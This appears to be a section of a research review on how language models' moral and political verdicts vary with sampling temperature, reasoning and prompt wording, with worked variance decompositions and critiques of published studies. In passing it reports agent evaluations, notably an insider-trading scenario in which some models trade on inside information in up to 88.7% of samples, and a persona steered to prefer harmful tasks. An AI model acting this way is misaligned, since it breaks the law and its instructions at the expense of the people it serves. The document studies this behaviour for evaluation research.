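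The effect of changing the temperature can also be calculated from the logits. Debevc and colleagues did this for the four largest models, tracking response entropy and prompt sensitivity at temperatures from 0 to 2. The smaller models stayed near the centre of the compass at every temperature, so their results were uninformative. For the large models, lowering the temperature reduced response entropy and increased prompt sensitivity, while the total stayed roughly flat. The researchers conclude that greedy decoding can make a model look more stable than it is, because repeated runs agree even though a small change to the prompt changes the result.

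The total variance need not stay flat as the temperature falls. When a model leans the same way on a proposition under every prompt, lowering the temperature reduces the variance, as in the example with 1.5 added to the gaps. If a prompt pushed many answers in the same political direction, lowering the temperature would increase the variance, because the shifts would add up across the questionnaire and grow as the temperature fell. The flat total was found for these models on this test, and another questionnaire might give a different result.

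The sweep may also understate how much prompts matter. It plots what the paper calls residual prompt sensitivity, which elsewhere in the paper means the variation that remains after removing the average effects of language, phrasing and the other factors. If it means the same here, the sweep leaves out those average effects, and the total might not be as flat with them included.

Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1, partly because they say it maximises the political signal, the distance between the average positions of different personas. But they also report that this signal declines steadily as the temperature rises, which would put its maximum at 0. A better argument for 1 is that it doesn't exaggerate prompt sensitivity. But that argument holds only if the split between sampling randomness and prompt variation at temperature 1 is the correct one, which the experiment can't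 establish.

### Why the same temperature means different things

As the temperature fell to 0, the Gemma models' curves stayed fairly flat, while the Qwen models' curves were steep and showed a large shift from response entropy to prompt sensitivity. At temperature 1, Qwen's prompt sensitivity was lower on the social axis than on the economic axis, but under greedy decoding it was higher.

The size of the logit gaps could explain this. If all the gaps in the four-wording example were ten times larger, the probabilities at temperature 1 would be above 99% or below 1%, and about 99% of the variance would lie between prompts. Lowering the temperature would then change almost nothing. Debevc and colleagues suggest that Gemma's later training made it overconfident in this way, as if it had a low temperature built in, while Qwen kept more of its uncertainty. They did not test this explanation,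 and the two model families differ in many other ways.

There is more direct evidence that models at the same temperature can differ greatly in how sharply they answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 1.35 million trials, all at temperature 1. He first had each model rate how acceptable the two courses of action were, on several scales and in several wordings, and combined the ratings into a stance $\theta$ between −1 and 1. He then asked for one-word verdicts in pairs of forms that differed in a single feature, such as whether "yes" or "no" stood for a given choice. To describe the results he fitted

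$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of the same choice under the two forms, $m$ is the pull of the feature, and $s$ measures how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. The number $s$ divides the stance just as the temperature divides a logit gap. Across models, settings and features it ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, although the temperature was always 1.

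Huang used two open models to check that $s$ was not simply the sampling temperature. He estimated the temperature by comparing sampled answers with the logits and got 1.00 and 0.90, close to the true setting. The fitted values of $s$ were between 0.27 and 0.30, and fell by about half when he switched on the models' reasoning. If reasoning only halved $s$, it would affect the four-wording example in the same way as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, raising the share of variance between prompts from 14% to 40%.

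But reasoning also changes how much the wording affects answers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between a pair of yes-or-no forms shrank from 0.91 to 0.22 (the maximum is 1). In Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning almost eliminated the effect of option order, but the effect of the words "yes" and "no" persisted. Sharper answers increase the between-prompt share and weaker wording effects reduce it, so we can't predict how the split will change when a model starts to reason.

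Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the open models Huang tested, comes close to the bottom row of the table. Its stance varied by 0.345 between equivalent rating forms, but the typical variation within a single form was zero, so a test using only one form would typically have shown no inconsistency.

Temperature can change the split without changing a model's average score. Didenko and colleagues compared temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended settings on a benchmark of cultural values and found no significant difference in the scores of any of eleven models. They describe temperature as a benign factor, which seems right for ranking models by their averages. But a stable average is compatible with any of the splits in the table for the four-wording example, since the average is 50% in every row.

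### What four answer tokens leave out

Debevc and colleagues read only the probabilities of the four answer labels, which gives exact values with little computation but discards everything else the model might have written. Suppose the four labels together have a probability of 2%, and the other 98% goes to the first words of refusals or requests for clarification. Once rescaled to add up to 1, the four probabilities would still look like an ordinary opinion.

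Reading only the yes and no tokens can hide variation between prompts. Suppose two wordings each get four times as many yeses as noes, but one also gets a refusal half the time. Those tokens would show no difference between the wordings, but users would notice one at once. Himmelreich's rewording of the lever question mainly changed whether GPT-4o gave a clear answer, and this method would have missed part of that effect. The split between sampling randomness and prompt variation therefore depends on which replies count as answers, as well as on the temperature.

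The method also limits the finding to one-token answers, whose ranking doesn't depend on the temperature. Debevc and colleagues use this in a separate analysis, taking the most likely option each time to check whether a model's answers to individual propositions leaned the same way politically.

### Reasoning as part of the prompt

A model responds to text the same way whether the text was sampled or typed by a person, and this includes the model's own reasoning. A random difference early in a reply therefore affects the rest of the reply as a change of prompt would.

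Suppose a model is asked whether a nurse should tell a patient about a colleague's minor error. In half of its runs, the reasoning opens with the patient's right to know, and the model says yes 95% of the time. In the other half, it opens with the harm to the colleague's career, and the model says yes 15% of the time. Overall, the model says yes 55% of the time, with a within-prompt variance of 0.2475. Of this, 0.0875 comes from sampling the final answer and 0.16 from the difference between the two openings.

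Now suppose the researcher writes one of the two openings into the start of the reply herself, using each equally often. The model gives the same answers at the same rates. But each opening is now part of the prompt, so the 0.16 counts as between-prompt variance. The only thing that has changed is who supplied the opening sentence. (The match is exact only if she can write directly into the model's reply. Chat systems mark which text comes from the user, so the same sentence in a user's message could have a different effect.)

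With reasoning included, the division has three parts. Let $p_{s,r}$ be the probability of a yes after prompt $s$ and reasoning $r$, and let $p_s$ be its average over the reasoning the model might produce for that prompt. Then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\text{average of } p_{s,r}(1-p_{s,r})}_{\text{final draw}}+\underbrace{\text{average over } s \text{ of the variance of } p_{s,r}}_{\text{reasoning}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of } p_s}_{\text{prompts}}$$

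The middle term comes from sampling but works the same way as prompt variation. It was only about 4% of the variance in Sun and Zhang's nappy experiment, but it could be nearly all of the within-prompt variance in a model that reasons at length.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that texts contain forking tokens, where swapping one likely token for another changes the outcome. For example, a model working out who the British head of state is may name a different person if it happens to write that the current year is 2021 instead of 2024.

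For moral choices, the best evidence comes from replacing a model's reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) describes an experiment with three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, on 30 cases for which human experts had written an argument for each of two possible actions. The researchers recorded which action each model chose after its own reasoning, then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument, which sometimes supported the model's choice and sometimes opposed it, and recorded the choice again. They conclude that the content of the reasoning can materially change the final action. The experiment is weaker evidence of how often chance differences in reasoning change a verdict, because an expert's argument is probably more one-sided than most of the reasoning a model writes itself.

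A more precise method is to interrupt the reasoning and restart it. In *Thought Branches* (2025), a small reasoning model answered factual multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers took reasoning that the model had written with the hint and added it, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. After each addition, they had the model finish 100 times and recorded the distribution of answers. If the answers still lean towards B, an effect that began in the prompt is now carried by the sampled text, so the blurring runs in both directions. Nobody seems to have applied this method to repeated reasoning about a value question, although it would measure the middle term directly.

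### Long answers

Asking for a longer answer changes the prompt and increases the amount of sampled text, so its effect is hard to assign to either source. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that models express in short and long answers. They tested five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and each action came with a list of values, such as honesty or privacy.

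For the short answers, the model only chose an action. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and estimated each value's strength with TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

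The two sets of value scores were only weakly correlated. Some of the difference must come from the scoring methods, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. But scores also differed between long answers of different lengths, which were all scored the same way. Scores from ten and twenty arguments agreed better with each other than either did with scores from five.

Nair and Wang also drew ten long answers to the same prompts at a temperature of 0.9 and compared the value rankings from each pair. The agreement between these samples measures sampling randomness, which limits how well short and long answers could agree. If rankings from repeated samples correlate at only 0.5, short and long answers that express the same underlying values would also correlate at about 0.5, so a weak correlation between lengths is not in itself evidence that the prompt changed the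 model's values. One model family, OLMo, was inconsistent between samples, and Nair and Wang suggest that this may explain why its short and long answers agreed so poorly.

These were small models from 2024, and newer ones look steadier, at least in their verdicts. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models three times in each mode, with reasoning off and on. The majority verdict changed between modes on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Within a single mode, the three verdicts disagreed on 0 to 7 scenarios. Didenko and colleagues found that answers with and without reasoning matched on 90–97% of items.

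If a model's reasoning often varied enough to change its verdict, Madur should have seen more disagreement between repeats. But three samples are a weak test, because a model that gives its minority verdict 10% of the time will still agree with itself on all three runs in 73% of cases. Some models also hardly reasoned. Claude used 33 reasoning tokens on average, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Changes between modes were also about as common as disagreements between repeats, so chance could account for some of those changes.

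Debevc and colleagues also ran a version of their test, in English only, in which the models wrote an answer before choosing an option. When Qwen 3 used its thinking mode, its positions varied less across prompt configurations. On the social axis, the typical standard deviation was 56% of its value without thinking, and on the economic axis it was 85%. But the average economic position also moved 0.33 points to the left, so reasoning did more than reduce the variation around a fixed position. The two modes used different temperatures, top-p thresholds and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The study could cleanly separate sampling randomness from the effect of the prompts when it read only logits, but Debevc and colleagues note that doing so for written text would take more repeated answers.

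### What remains of the distinction

The distinction between sampling randomness and prompt variation still holds if it is defined by procedure. Variation between runs of the same prompt at fixed settings counts as within-prompt variance, even if it arises over a thousand tokens of reasoning. Within-prompt and between-prompt variance are both exactly defined once a researcher has stated the temperature and other sampling settings, the answer format and the set of prompts.

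The between-prompt share depends on the set of prompts as much as on the temperature. If users sent only the two middle wordings from the first example, with gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, the share at temperature 1 would be 6%. With only the two outer wordings, it would be 21%. A claim that a model's inconsistency is mostly noise, or mostly sensitivity to wording, means little without the temperature and the set of prompts.

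For one-token answers, the logit gaps don't depend on the temperature. Apart from rounding, the weights and the prompts determine the gaps, and anyone who has the gaps can calculate the split between sampling randomness and prompt variation at any temperature. A study that published gaps of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 would be more useful than one that published only the split at one temperature, such as 14% or 75%.

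No such list exists for a model that reasons before answering, because changing the temperature also changes which lines of reasoning it produces and how often. This is one reason Libert and colleagues attribute moral competence to a whole configuration of model, sampling settings, tools and surrounding software, rather than to the weights alone. To find the split for such a model at another temperature, a researcher has to run the experiment again.

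## How large each source of variation is

Published estimates of the effect of rewording range from almost nothing to 99 percentage points. Differences between models explain some of this range, but much of it seems to come from which questions the researchers asked, how thoroughly they reworded them and how they scored the answers.

### Three dilemmas for AI agents

The largest estimates come from the main experiment by Libert and colleagues, who tested nine models in three scenarios. Two were the elderly customer's upgrade and the question about data policy. In the third, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak, and an engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for a legal review. Each of the five levels of stakes had five paraphrases, all complete rewrites, and the researchers drew 100 samples from each paraphrase at temperature 0.7.

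To allow for chance, Libert and colleagues calculated the variance of the five verdict rates at each level of stakes and subtracted the part that chance would produce. If $\hat p_k$ is the observed rate for paraphrase $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average of the five, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2-\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{100}$$

The last term is the variance of a rate estimated from 100 samples when its true value is $\bar p$. (If the result is negative, they set it to 0.) The first term can't exceed 0.30, which it reaches when three wordings always get one answer and the other two always get the opposite. The stability score is then

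$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{\text{average of }\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{0.30}}$$

with the average taken over the five levels of stakes. A score of 1 means that wording makes no difference, and a score near 0 means that it decides almost everything. Rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at every level would give a score of 0.43.

Without the correction, a model that took the action half the time on every wording would score about 0.91 instead of 1, or about 0.71 with only ten samples per wording.

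For each model, Libert and colleagues also report the widest gap between two paraphrases at the same level of stakes. It was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 88 for Kimi K2.6. The smallest were 55 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 46 for Mistral Large. Each figure is the largest of 15 comparisons, so it overstates the usual effect of rewording. A model that chose at random on every prompt would have a widest gap of about 20 points, and all nine models are far above that.

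Some of the same models were almost perfectly stable in the industrial leak scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large scored 0.99 or 1.00 there on an overall measure, which is the fourth root of the product of stability and three other scores. None of the four scores can exceed 1, so each model's stability must have been at least 0.94. But Gemini's rates differed by 77 points between two paraphrases of a different scenario, so a model's sensitivity to wording on one question is a poor guide to its sensitivity on another.

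### Two ways to get a low decisiveness score

Libert and colleagues measure decisiveness with the formula

$$D=1-4\times\text{average of }\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

They take a low score to mean that the same prompt gets opposite verdicts on roughly half of all runs. But $\bar p$ is an average over five paraphrases, so a model can also score low by giving firm answers that differ between paraphrases. Suppose one model recommends the upgrade 60% of the time on every wording, while another always recommends it on three wordings and never on the other two. Both have an average of 60% and a decisiveness of 0.04, although the second, like Model B, always gives the same answer to the same wording.

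The stability score tells these models apart, since it is about 1 for the first and about 0 for the second. In fact, the two scores together give the split between sampling randomness and prompt variation. By the law of total variance, $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the total variance at one level of stakes, and the part that lies between the five wordings is four-fifths of $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$. Substituting the two scores gives

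$$\text{share of variance between wordings}=\frac{0.96\,(1-S)^2}{1-D}$$

For Llama 3.3 on the data-policy question, $S$ was 0.59 and $D$ was 0.15, so about 19% of the variance was between wordings and 81% was within them. Two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 34% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the upgrade, with scores of 0.76 and 0.83, about a third of the variance was between wordings. In both cases chance accounted for more of the inconsistency than wording did, although the paper's headline result is about wording. These are only two of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, and others must divide differently, because where two paraphrases are 99 points apart, the model hardly ever contradicts itself on either of them.

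### Ten survey questions

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. The questions covered matters such as trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. Nine of the models were small open ones with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

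$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of ten answers to one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers under 30 system prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 valid model-question pairs (42%), and its median was 0.87.

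The 42% measures how often a researcher would struggle to tell one model's position from another's, not how large either source of noise is, because the "signal" is the difference between models. Suppose the two noise terms for one model add up to half a point on a ten-point scale. The noise-to-signal ratio is 1.25 if the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, and 0.25 if they have a standard deviation of 2, even though the model is equally steady in both cases.

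Nguyen and Ahmad combined the two sources by adding their standard deviations, which they describe as a conservative choice. If the sources are independent and equally large, this overstates the combined noise by 41%. For the open models, they measured seed noise at temperature 1 and prompt noise at temperature 0, which tends to exaggerate prompt noise. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran at their default temperature throughout and gave one answer per system prompt, so the prompt term for these two models includes sampling noise, which is then counted twice in the sum.

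Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a random seed, so Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at deterministic settings and recorded a seed noise of 0 on every question. That 0 doesn't measure how consistent Claude's answers are under ordinary sampling, and Nguyen and Ahmad warn that Claude's ratios are lower limits. They could have measured its sampling noise without a seed by asking the same question ten times at an ordinary temperature.

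The 30 system prompts combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being, a typical person or a world citizen, and left the survey questions unchanged. Most of these differences are trivial, although someone answering as a world citizen might reasonably express less national pride. On a two-dimensional map of cultural values, changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, a distance comparable to that between countries, and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

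Models from the same company also differed. Under the same procedure, the ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on two for GPT-4o-mini. Nguyen and Ahmad have no firm explanation for the difference.

### Studies that find steady answers

Other researchers have found little variation of either kind. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 50 medical dilemmas, ten times each at temperature 1. Each dilemma had two options that physicians had judged reasonable. In one, a very premature baby has severe bleeding in the brain, and the model must recommend either continuing intensive care, as the parents ask, or withdrawing the ventilator. The typical model made the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the cases. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and that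 model did so on 92%.

They then tested three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on reworded cases. They identified the ethically relevant phrases, such as a description of what the patient wants, and rewrote them one at a time, changing between 20% and 100% of the words. At every level of rewriting, fewer than 9% of runs on average departed from the model's usual recommendation, compared with 3% when the original text was run again. Reversing the ethical content of the phrases raised the figure to 23%.

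This test is well designed because it includes both a repeat of the original and a change that ought to matter. One limit is that most of the text stayed the same, even when every word of a phrase changed. Another is that each case listed its two options in a fixed order, so a habit of choosing the first option would have looked like a consistent judgment.

Madur included ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios in his comparison of models with reasoning on and off. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs. Across the five models and two modes, there were 6 mismatches in 100 comparisons, about as often as verdicts varied when he repeated the same prompt. He concludes that recent models are much less sensitive to paraphrase than older research suggests. That may be true, but ten pairs are too few to show it for any one model. A model that changed its verdict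 on 20% of paraphrases would still have a 38% chance of changing at most one of the ten.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used far more questions. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence, and counted how often ten models chose each value. They also gave the models a 40-item questionnaire in which respondents rate how similar they are to the people described. They used five versions of the prompt for each task and measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of a value's score divided by its mean. This was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the multiple-choice questions. In a separate check on four models, changing the temperature between 0, 0.5 and 1 did not significantly change the totals.

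The 2.5% figure applies to totals, where changes on individual questions can cancel out. Each value appears as an option 6,000 times, so a model choosing at random would pick it about 1,500 times. Suppose a new prompt changed one choice in five, without favoring any value. Each value would lose about 300 choices and gain about 300 others, so its total would typically move by less than 2%. But a user who asked one of those questions would have a 20% chance of getting different advice.

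The comparison with the questionnaire is also uneven. Each value's score there is based on a few items, so changes are less likely to cancel out. The five questionnaire prompts also set somewhat different tasks. In one, the model had to judge how well each description matched its "personality", while in another it had to answer as an individual reflecting on an internal state. The results fit the idea that models' choices are steadier than their descriptions of themselves, but they could also reflect differences in the number of items and in the prompts.

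### Comparing rewording with repetition

The effect of a wording change is only meaningful when compared with the variation from repetition alone, and both have to be measured the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that small edits to their Reddit stories changed verdicts no more often than repetition did, but they measured the two differently. Their figure for repetition is the share of stories on which three runs did not all agree, while their figure for edits is the share of single runs that differed from the majority of those three.

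When a model's verdict varies between two options, the probability that three runs will not all agree is always higher than the probability that a fourth run will differ from their majority. If the model gives the less common verdict 10% of the time, these probabilities are 27% and about 12%. In general, the second is between a third and two-thirds of the first. The table uses this range to estimate how many flips repetition alone would have caused.

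| Model | Three runs did not all agree | Flips expected from repetition | Flips after small edits | Flips after a change of viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1–3% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2–4% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3–7% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4–9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

For three of the four models, small edits seem to have changed a few verdicts that repetition would not have changed. For DeepSeek, chance could explain all the changes. For every model, retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect than repetition.

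### Strong preferences and near ties

A change of wording can pull a model equally hard on two questions but change its answer to only one. The formula that Huang (not the Huang who led *Knowing But Not Doing*) fitted to yes-or-no verdicts shows why. It combines the model's stance $\theta$, the pull $m$ of the wording, and a number $s$ that is small when verdicts change sharply.

Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.15. If the model strongly favours an action, with a stance of 0.9, it endorses the action more than 99% of the time under one form and 98% under the other. If it leans only slightly in favour, with a stance of 0.1, it endorses the action 93% of the time under one form and 21% under the other. The same pull changes the endorsement rate by 2 percentage points in the first case and about 73 in the second. Huang calls the first case saturation and distinguishes it from real robustness,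 which would require a small $m$.

Saturation may explain much of the stability in the medical dilemmas. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the ethical content of phrases, 77% of runs still gave the usual recommendation. A patient's wishes are one consideration among several, so there is no reason to expect every recommendation to change. But if reversing a phrase doesn't change most recommendations, paraphrasing it is unlikely to change them either.

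A question that divides people may not be a close call for a model. In 24 of the 50 medical cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same option, but the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the panel most. So researchers can't find the questions on which a model is nearly evenly split by choosing dilemmas that people find hard.

Libert and colleagues reworded the insider-trading scenario in many ways and sampled each version 300 times at temperature 0.7. The three models that had never broken the law at any temperature also never did so in 27,000 reworded trials. Among the other four, each model's rate of lawbreaking varied by 49 to 89 percentage points across versions.

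van Nuenen and Sachdeva offer what looks like more direct evidence. They sampled 200 stories 15 times each and found that the stories on which a model varied most were also those on which rewording most often changed its verdict. Depending on the model, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.49. To keep the two measures separate, they compared the reworded verdicts with the first run and measured variability from the other 14.

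This precaution doesn't remove all the overlap, because the first run is also a random draw. For stories with a variability score of 0.4, which corresponds to a 65–35 split between two verdicts, the statistical model predicts flips on 35–55% of rewordings. Two runs of an identical prompt with that split disagree 45% of the time, so chance alone could produce all the flips on those stories. On the steadiest stories, the model predicts flips on 15–25% of rewordings, whereas repeating the same prompt would change only about 3% of verdicts. The correlation between variability scores and flips may mostly reflect sampling randomness, which raises both.

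Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment provides better support. An option's position decided more choices when the two options were closer in utility. They read the logits directly, so sampling noise could not have caused this pattern.

### How much of the text changes

Studies that rewrite the whole prompt tend to find larger effects than those that change a phrase. Libert and colleagues tested this by changing one feature of the insider-trading scenario at a time. They measured each effect with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (the change has no association with the verdict) to 1 (the change determines the verdict).

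Changing the name of the AI system, its manager, its tools or the traded stock gave values between 0.11 and 0.16, averaged over the four models that sometimes broke the law. Changing the company's name, which also appears in every email address, or the formatting gave values between 0.20 and 0.25. Rewriting the sentences gave more than 0.53. These results fit the difference between the main experiment, which used full rewrites, and the medical study, which changed one phrase at a time. They also fit the Reddit results, where removing a sentence had much less effect than retelling the story.

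This is in some tension with Chandak and colleagues' finding that replacing all the words in a phrase had hardly more effect than replacing a fifth of them. Their models had strong preferences on most cases, which may have left little room for any effect. The phrases were also a small part of each case.

A large rewrite is harder to classify as a pure paraphrase because each changed sentence could make the customer seem more vulnerable or the engineer more trustworthy, even if all the facts and numbers stay the same. Such differences could explain some of the effect of full rewrites. They are a much less plausible explanation for the effect of changing a company's name. Llama 3.3 never traded on inside information with some names, but did so in up to 88.7% of samples in other versions of the scenario.

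### How the model has to answer

The instructions for answering can matter more than the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left 100 stories unedited and changed only how they asked for a verdict. Asking for an explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 22.5%. Of the four models, GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts on repeated prompts, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts.

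These rates are probably higher than a typical Reddit user would see, because the researchers chose the 100 stories so that each of four verdicts was equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, the verdict least likely to change. Comparing the 22.5% with the 7.5% for small edits therefore exaggerates how much more the instructions matter.

The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when the prompt asked for a verdict, but in only 9.2% when it contained just the story. Many replies to the story alone blamed nobody and offered support or practical advice instead. Sampling noise would not produce a shift that large in one direction. Reasoning did not solve the problem either, as four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall in a follow-up on the same stories.

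Huang had models rate each course of action in 24 equivalent ways. After he subtracted sampling variance, a model's stance typically varied by 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, and by no more than 0.21 in any model or reasoning setting. Yes-or-no questions produced much larger effects. The largest was 0.91, the difference between asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning whether it approved of an action and asking whether it opposed it. About 0.70 of this came from a tendency to choose the word "no" and 0.21 from a tendency to choose the option printed last.

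Reversing the question misses some biases. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, showed almost no difference between the approving and opposing forms. But when the letters A and B stood for the two verdicts, it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stood for it. An evaluator who used only yes-or-no questions would have ranked Luna among the least biased models in the study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased.

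Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it. The stances from these free replies agreed well with the ratings (typical correlation 0.87). On these dilemmas, at least, much of the apparent instability came from the yes-or-no format and disappeared when the models could answer another way.

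## Whether variation across prompts hides a value or is the value

In the dilemmas for AI agents, paraphrasing a prompt could change a model's verdict rate by up to 99 points. Libert and colleagues offer two explanations and think their data fit both. The first is that the model has a hidden policy, a settled way of deciding such cases, and the wording of each prompt adds error when researchers try to observe it. The error could come from conflicting training goals, from training that carries over badly to new situations, or from limits in moral reasoning. The second is that the inconsistent verdicts are the policy, with no hidden one behind them, because a model that predicts the next token by its nature responds to surface wording.

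The two explanations call for different remedies. If there is a hidden policy, a developer can train the model to ignore wording. Libert and colleagues argue that if no such policy exists, training a model's outputs cannot be enough, even in principle. Developers would instead have to look for deployment settings in which the model happens to behave consistently, and rely on guardrails and oversight.

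The argument from next-token prediction is weaker than it looks, because every program that reads text starts from the exact characters. A calculator that accepts both "7 × 8" and "seven times eight" gives 56 for each because it converts them to the same numbers before multiplying. Language models can do something similar with facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy hardly changed between an essay and a vlog. It is an open question whether models also form the same internal judgment from different wordings of a moral question before they answer.

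### What each hypothesis predicts

Let $g_s$ be the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" on wording $s$. If there is a hidden value $v$, then

$$g_s=v+e_s$$

where $e_s$ is the error that the wording adds. If the errors cancel out on average, the average gap over many wordings approaches $v$. With errors that have a standard deviation of 2, for example, an average over 100 wordings has a standard error of 0.2.

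Someone who denies there is a hidden value can write the same equation, because any list of numbers has an average. The hypotheses differ in what they predict when a second researcher uses another kind of wording. Suppose 100 formal wordings of a question about euthanasia have an average gap of 1.5, and 100 casual ones have an average gap of −1. Adding more wordings of each kind would not bring the averages together, so there seems to be no single $v$. A defender of the hidden value could reply that casual wording biases the answer, as sunlight biases a thermometer, but she would need independent evidence that the formal wordings are accurate.

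The hypotheses also make different predictions about unseen contexts. If the model has a hidden value, measurements from one set of prompts should predict what it does elsewhere, such as the advice it gives or the tasks it chooses. If it has no hidden value, those measurements should predict its behavior only on similar prompts.

A hidden value should correspond to something inside the model that stays the same when a paraphrase reverses the verdict. If the variation is itself the value, whatever determines the verdict should change with the wording.

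Retraining can also test whether the variation hides a value. If it does, training the model on a few wordings should make it consistent on many others, and its verdict should settle near its average before retraining. If it doesn't, training might make the model consistent only on the wordings used, or it might install whichever verdict the training examples favour.

### A direction that tracks preferences

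Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the internals of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from mathematics problems to requests for help with scams. They then used these choices to fit a utility for each task, following Mazeika and colleagues.

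As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Gilg and colleagues recorded the activations $x$ at the end of each task and fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum:

$$\hat\mu=w\cdot x+b$$

They chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat\mu$ as close as possible to the task's utility. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

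A probe could achieve this by recognising a task's topic, without detecting how the model rates the task. To check, they fitted the same kind of probe to a separate model that only encodes text, and it predicted less well. They also kept the tasks the same and changed the models' preferences with instructions such as "you adore cheese". Changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese then had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices.

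In a harder test, the researchers gave Gemma the persona of a cruel character and added prepared replies to harmful and harmless requests. The probe normally scored the harmless replies higher, but under this persona it scored the harmful ones higher. The scores from the probe on the text encoder did not reverse. The clean reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, the difference between the scores for harmful and harmless replies shrank but did not reverse.

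To test whether the direction $w$ influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added a multiple of it to Gemma's activations over the first task's text and subtracted it over the second's. As they increased the multiple from −6% to 6% of the activations' usual size, Gemma's rate of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect. The same $w$, which they had learned without any persona, also raised that rate under six personas, on average from about 5% to 95%. It could make the cruel persona choose harmless tasks, so it does not just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

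This counts against an extreme version of the second hypothesis, in which wording produces a verdict without anything like an evaluation. It is much weaker evidence for a hidden value. Several personas share the scale that the probe measures, but each persona puts the tasks in different places on it. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that all the personas lean towards, and found no clear sign of one.

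Even the sharing across personas is partial. The cruel persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, and the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, or only about 6% of the variance. Steering with $w$ did not work on Qwen. Probes hardly transferred between the original Qwen and a copy that was trained, rather than prompted, to be sadistic, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Probes did transfer among small Llama models that other researchers had trained to have different characters. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", while the later version claims only that some preference information transfers.

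A persona is also a legitimate reason for a model's preferences to change, so these tests do not show what happens inside the model when a rewording that keeps the meaning reverses its judgment.

### Value ladders

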